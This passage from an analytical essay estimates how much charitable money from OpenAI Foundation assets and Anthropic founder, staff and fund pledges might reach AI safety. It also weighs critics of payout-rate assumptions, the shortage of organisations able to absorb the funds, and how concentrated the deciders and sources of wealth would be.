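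Much of that money has gone to causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of three initial priorities, alongside life sciences and curing diseases. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 American nonprofits that would share $50 million for local services, arts and journalism.

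The OpenAI Foundation could matter to AI safety even if the field stays a small part of its work. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this rule doesn't apply to it, but Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. Five percent of its $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the foundation would give almost as much to the field as Coefficient does now.

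Berger also expects the foundation to make its own decisions without deferring to Coefficient. But the two funders recruit from some of the same places. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the foundation's work on disease, came from Coefficient, and Berger told Smith that the two funders' chosen areas overlap a good deal.

### What Anthropic's founders, staff and shareholders are giving

Anthropic's charitable money will come from three groups with different amounts of control over it.

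The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a commitment that an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne valued at $112 billion at the offering price. That implies they own about 9% of the company and have pledged about 7.5% of it. They will keep control after giving the shares away because a company they set up holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust of people with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board.

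Staff can pledge shares to charity too, and Anthropic matches their pledges with shares of its own. About half the staff take part, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares Anthropic's announcements with its filing. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so that is roughly 2,650 people. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. The company pays it in Class N shares, which have no voting rights but the same economic rights as ordinary shares.

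The third part is new. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. In its filing eight days later, the company described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth about $75 billion.

The board may also add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offering price. The price must have closed above the new milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. If the company's value rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, and the board added the full amount, the fund would own about 7% of the company, or roughly $158 billion. That would more than double the fund's wealth, which gives it an unusually strong interest in the company's success.

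Anthropic says these three parts together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. At the listing valuation, that is about $300 billion. Subtracting the founders' $112 billion and the fund's $75 billion leaves about $113 billion for staff gifts and the match, though Anthropic has not published that split and the 20% is rounded.

### Pledged, restricted and spent

Newspaper totals for AI philanthropy often combine pledges, restricted money and money that working charities have received. Donors still own the shares they have pledged. Restricted money has left the donor or has a charitable purpose attached, but it may stay in an account for years. Neither can pay for research until it reaches a working charity.

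| Source | Rough value, $ billion | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 112 | Pledged; the founders still own the shares |
| Anthropic's staff and the match | 113 | Partly pledged, partly given |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 75 | Set aside, but inside a subsidiary Anthropic owns |
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 | Owned by a charity, almost entirely as OpenAI shares or rights to them |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitments in eight months of 2026 | 1 | Approved, with several hundred million dollars paid |

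*The Anthropic values use the listing price. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are from the end of 2025.*

The Public Benefit Fund is the least like an ordinary charity. It is a limited company rather than a registered charity, which lets it choose between different kinds of giving. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides who gets the money and could have the shares sold. Anthropic has said the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but that would still allow grants to think tanks that study AI policy.

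Staff donations face a different delay, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for a while after a listing. Some employees will then use donor-advised funds, which give them the tax deduction immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic works with Daffy, which offers these accounts.

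In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Stock doubts that all the staff will give as generously as they once planned. She argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on total wellbeing, can persuade themselves that their own luxuries serve the general good. She also mentions a report that most staff seem sincere and often discuss where to donate. Nobody will know whether her doubts are justified until the sales restrictions end, but staff can't take back the irrevocable gifts they have already made.

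### Ransohoff's estimate and its critics

The best-known estimate of the new money comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, forecast $37 billion to $100 billion a year of intended giving to all causes. Her lower figure starts with three pools of wealth, at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
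- The pledged 80% of the founders' share of Anthropic, or about $90 billion. She assumed the founders owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion.
- About $60 billion from Anthropic's staff.

The sum is $370 billion, and she assumed the donors would want to spend 10% a year. The $100 billion figure comes from doubling the valuations and raising the rate to 15%.

Anthropic's value has risen by two thirds since then, but the founders' pledge has grown by only about a quarter, because they owned less of the company than she assumed. The listing values for all of Anthropic's giving, including the new fund, plus her figure for OpenAI, add up to about $520 billion, and a tenth of that each year is $52 billion.

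The sceptics mostly dispute the 10% rate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, who put the usual rate for the very rich at about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10% or more. Reich similarly gave a range of 1% to 1.5%.

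Ransohoff has a partial answer. The 1.2% measures giving as a share of everything rich people own, while her $370 billion includes only wealth that a charity already holds or that someone has promised to give away. She said foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Berger put the average for donor-advised funds nearer 20%, but Reich objected that such averages include accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

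Each critic's rate may be right for a different pool:

| Assumption, applied to the $370 billion | Yearly giving, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 1.2% of everything | 4.4 |
| 5% of everything | 18.5 |
| OpenAI Foundation 5%, founders 1.2%, staff 20% | 24 |
| 10% of everything (Ransohoff's lower figure) | 37 |
| 15% of everything, at doubled valuations | 111 |

The mixed estimate of $24 billion seems the most reasonable for a normal year once the money is available, though half of it depends on staff emptying their donor-advised funds quickly. It is probably too high for 2027, because the OpenAI Foundation is still far below 5% and most Anthropic staff will only just have gained access to their shares.

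Donors with AI wealth may also spend faster than usual. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said in an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne that AI wealth comes with a sense of extreme peril and great promise that should make its donors act urgently. Reich argued that people who expect powerful AI within ten years ought to spend before then, if they are willing to act on their beliefs. Changes in share prices could raise or lower the total.

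### How much might reach AI safety?

None of these estimates is specific to AI safety. The table shows what the field would get each year from different shares of the total.

| All giving per year | 2% to AI safety | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.4 billion | $0.09 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.44 billion |
| $24 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $37 billion | $0.74 billion | $1.85 billion | $3.7 billion |

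The digest's total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. On the mixed estimate, new donors would have to give AI safety about 7% of their money to match that total.

Some evidence suggests that they will give more than that. Berger expects historically large increases for AI safety. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* criticizes the new donors' outlook but also predicts record amounts for the field, because these donors have spent years thinking about little except AI. Coefficient is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and more than half will go to AI safety. It is not a typical funder, but many Anthropic donors share its worries.

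The same people also have strong reasons to give to other causes. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose books influenced many of them, told the Associated Press that the windfall was an opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. At least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a government savings programme for American children, according to the Treasury secretary. A donor who works on AI safety all day may also feel that a malaria charity needs the money more.

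The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside safety researchers. Anthropic gave safety research as an example of work it keeps in-house because the work also has commercial value. The company's main example of what the fund might do was helping workers whom AI leaves worse off, possibly through direct payments. Anthropic could use the fund to support independent safety research, but it hasn't promised to.

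### Too few organisations to spend it

Money on this scale would be hard to spend well. Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year could pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. She concluded that far too few good organisations exist. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

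At $250,000 a year per person, including overheads, an extra $1 billion would pay for 4,000 people to work on AI safety for a year. They could fill more than 130 groups of 30 people, each about the size of the research staff FAR.AI plans to have. Each group would need leaders who can choose good research, and experienced researchers are scarce because AI companies want them too.

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It now encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, and it runs Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new organisations. It especially hopes to attract people who work at the leading AI companies.

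Some of these solutions increase spending faster than they increase research. Raising 20 researchers' pay from $300,000 to $450,000 costs a laboratory an extra $3 million a year for the same 20 people. The raise is worthwhile if they would otherwise have left for an AI company, but it makes spending a poor measure of progress. Spending on computing has a similar drawback, since part of it goes back to the AI companies when researchers pay to use their models.

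Several people who work with charities think Ransohoff exaggerated the shortage. *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector* challenges the idea that existing organisations can't use the money, and *Reflections* gives examples of small housing groups that achieved a lot once someone backed them. Geneva Global adds that charity needs fewer start-ups and more money for methods that already work. These are good objections for poverty or housing, where established groups are short of money. They apply less to technical AI safety, because few of its methods have a long record and its best-known groups are already growing as fast as they can hire. But they do apply to unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations with experience holding companies to account that have never received AI safety grants.

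A shortage of organisations also affects funder concentration. If Coefficient builds most of the institutions that can use large grants, donors who arrive in 2027 will be choosing mostly among its grantees. Their money may reduce Coefficient's share of each organisation's budget without much changing the research that Coefficient chose to support.

### Many new deciders, two companies

Whether this counts as diversification depends on what one measures. In a hypothetical future year, AI safety receives $3.5 billion: $1 billion from Good Ventures, $500 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $300 million from Anthropic's fund, $100 million from each of the company's seven founders, and $500,000 from each of 2,000 staff. The founders and staff follow Coefficient's advice for half of the money they give.

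| What one counts | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Original donors | 29% | 8.7 |
| Independent deciders | 53% | 3.2 |
| Sources of wealth | 57% | 2.3 |

With nearly nine donors in effect, the field would be far more diverse than it has ever been. But more than half the decisions would still come from one adviser, and more than half the money from one company. The last row slightly understates the concentration because it counts Good Ventures as separate from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tuna invested early.

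The new donors could help small applicants a lot. Someone who needs $30,000 has to persuade only one of the 2,650 employees who take part in the match. If each employee had a one in a thousand chance of funding the project, independently of the others, the project would have a 93% chance of finding a donor. Some of these employees may also understand the risks of their company's products better than any professional grantmaker, and may be willing to pay for research that Coefficient's staff consider weak.

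These donors aren't really independent, though. They passed the same company's hiring process, work in the same offices and talk to each other about where to give. Stock cites a former employee who recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two thirds of his equity to charity, so some of the donors may share views about giving as well as about AI. Most of them will also never hear about the project unless someone brings it to them.

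That gives advisers a lot of influence. In his conversation with Berger, Reich said wealthy people in Silicon Valley usually want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid a large staff. He said they can usually manage only two of the three, and his solution was to give through organisations such as Coefficient. His endorsement is more persuasive because he is better known as a critic of large-scale philanthropy, but he once sat on GiveWell's board and Asterisk receives money from Coefficient.

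Berger expected new donors' deference to groups like Coefficient to be "well under 50 percent". The example above fits that: Coefficient directs 34% of the money that doesn't come from Good Ventures, though it still directs 53% of the total. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and asked Berger about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", which Berger said it definitely wasn't.

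Grants from people at AI companies are most awkward for groups that investigate those companies. The largest donors to an institute that tests Claude could be people who built Claude, some of whom still run Anthropic. The institute might soften its reports even if no donor asked it to. If staff give anonymously through donor-advised funds, the institute won't know whom its findings might offend, but readers won't be able to check who paid for its reports.

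Funding tied to two AI companies is better than funding tied to one. A group that criticises Anthropic might find support at the OpenAI Foundation, and a group that criticises OpenAI might find it among donors with Anthropic wealth. A group funded equally by both could survive losing either. This helps groups that test one company's model. It helps less with a campaign to slow the whole industry, which could cost both sets of donors money, or with a think tank that wants strict limits on every large developer. Those groups will still need money from governments or from donors who made their fortunes outside AI.

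Anthropic could address some of these worries through the rules it chooses for its fund, and it has promised to publish governance details in the coming months. Under the present arrangement, an outside group seeking the fund's support to investigate Anthropic would have to ask Anthropic's own board. An independent board that could sell the shares and give to the company's critics would be a new kind of funder for AI safety.
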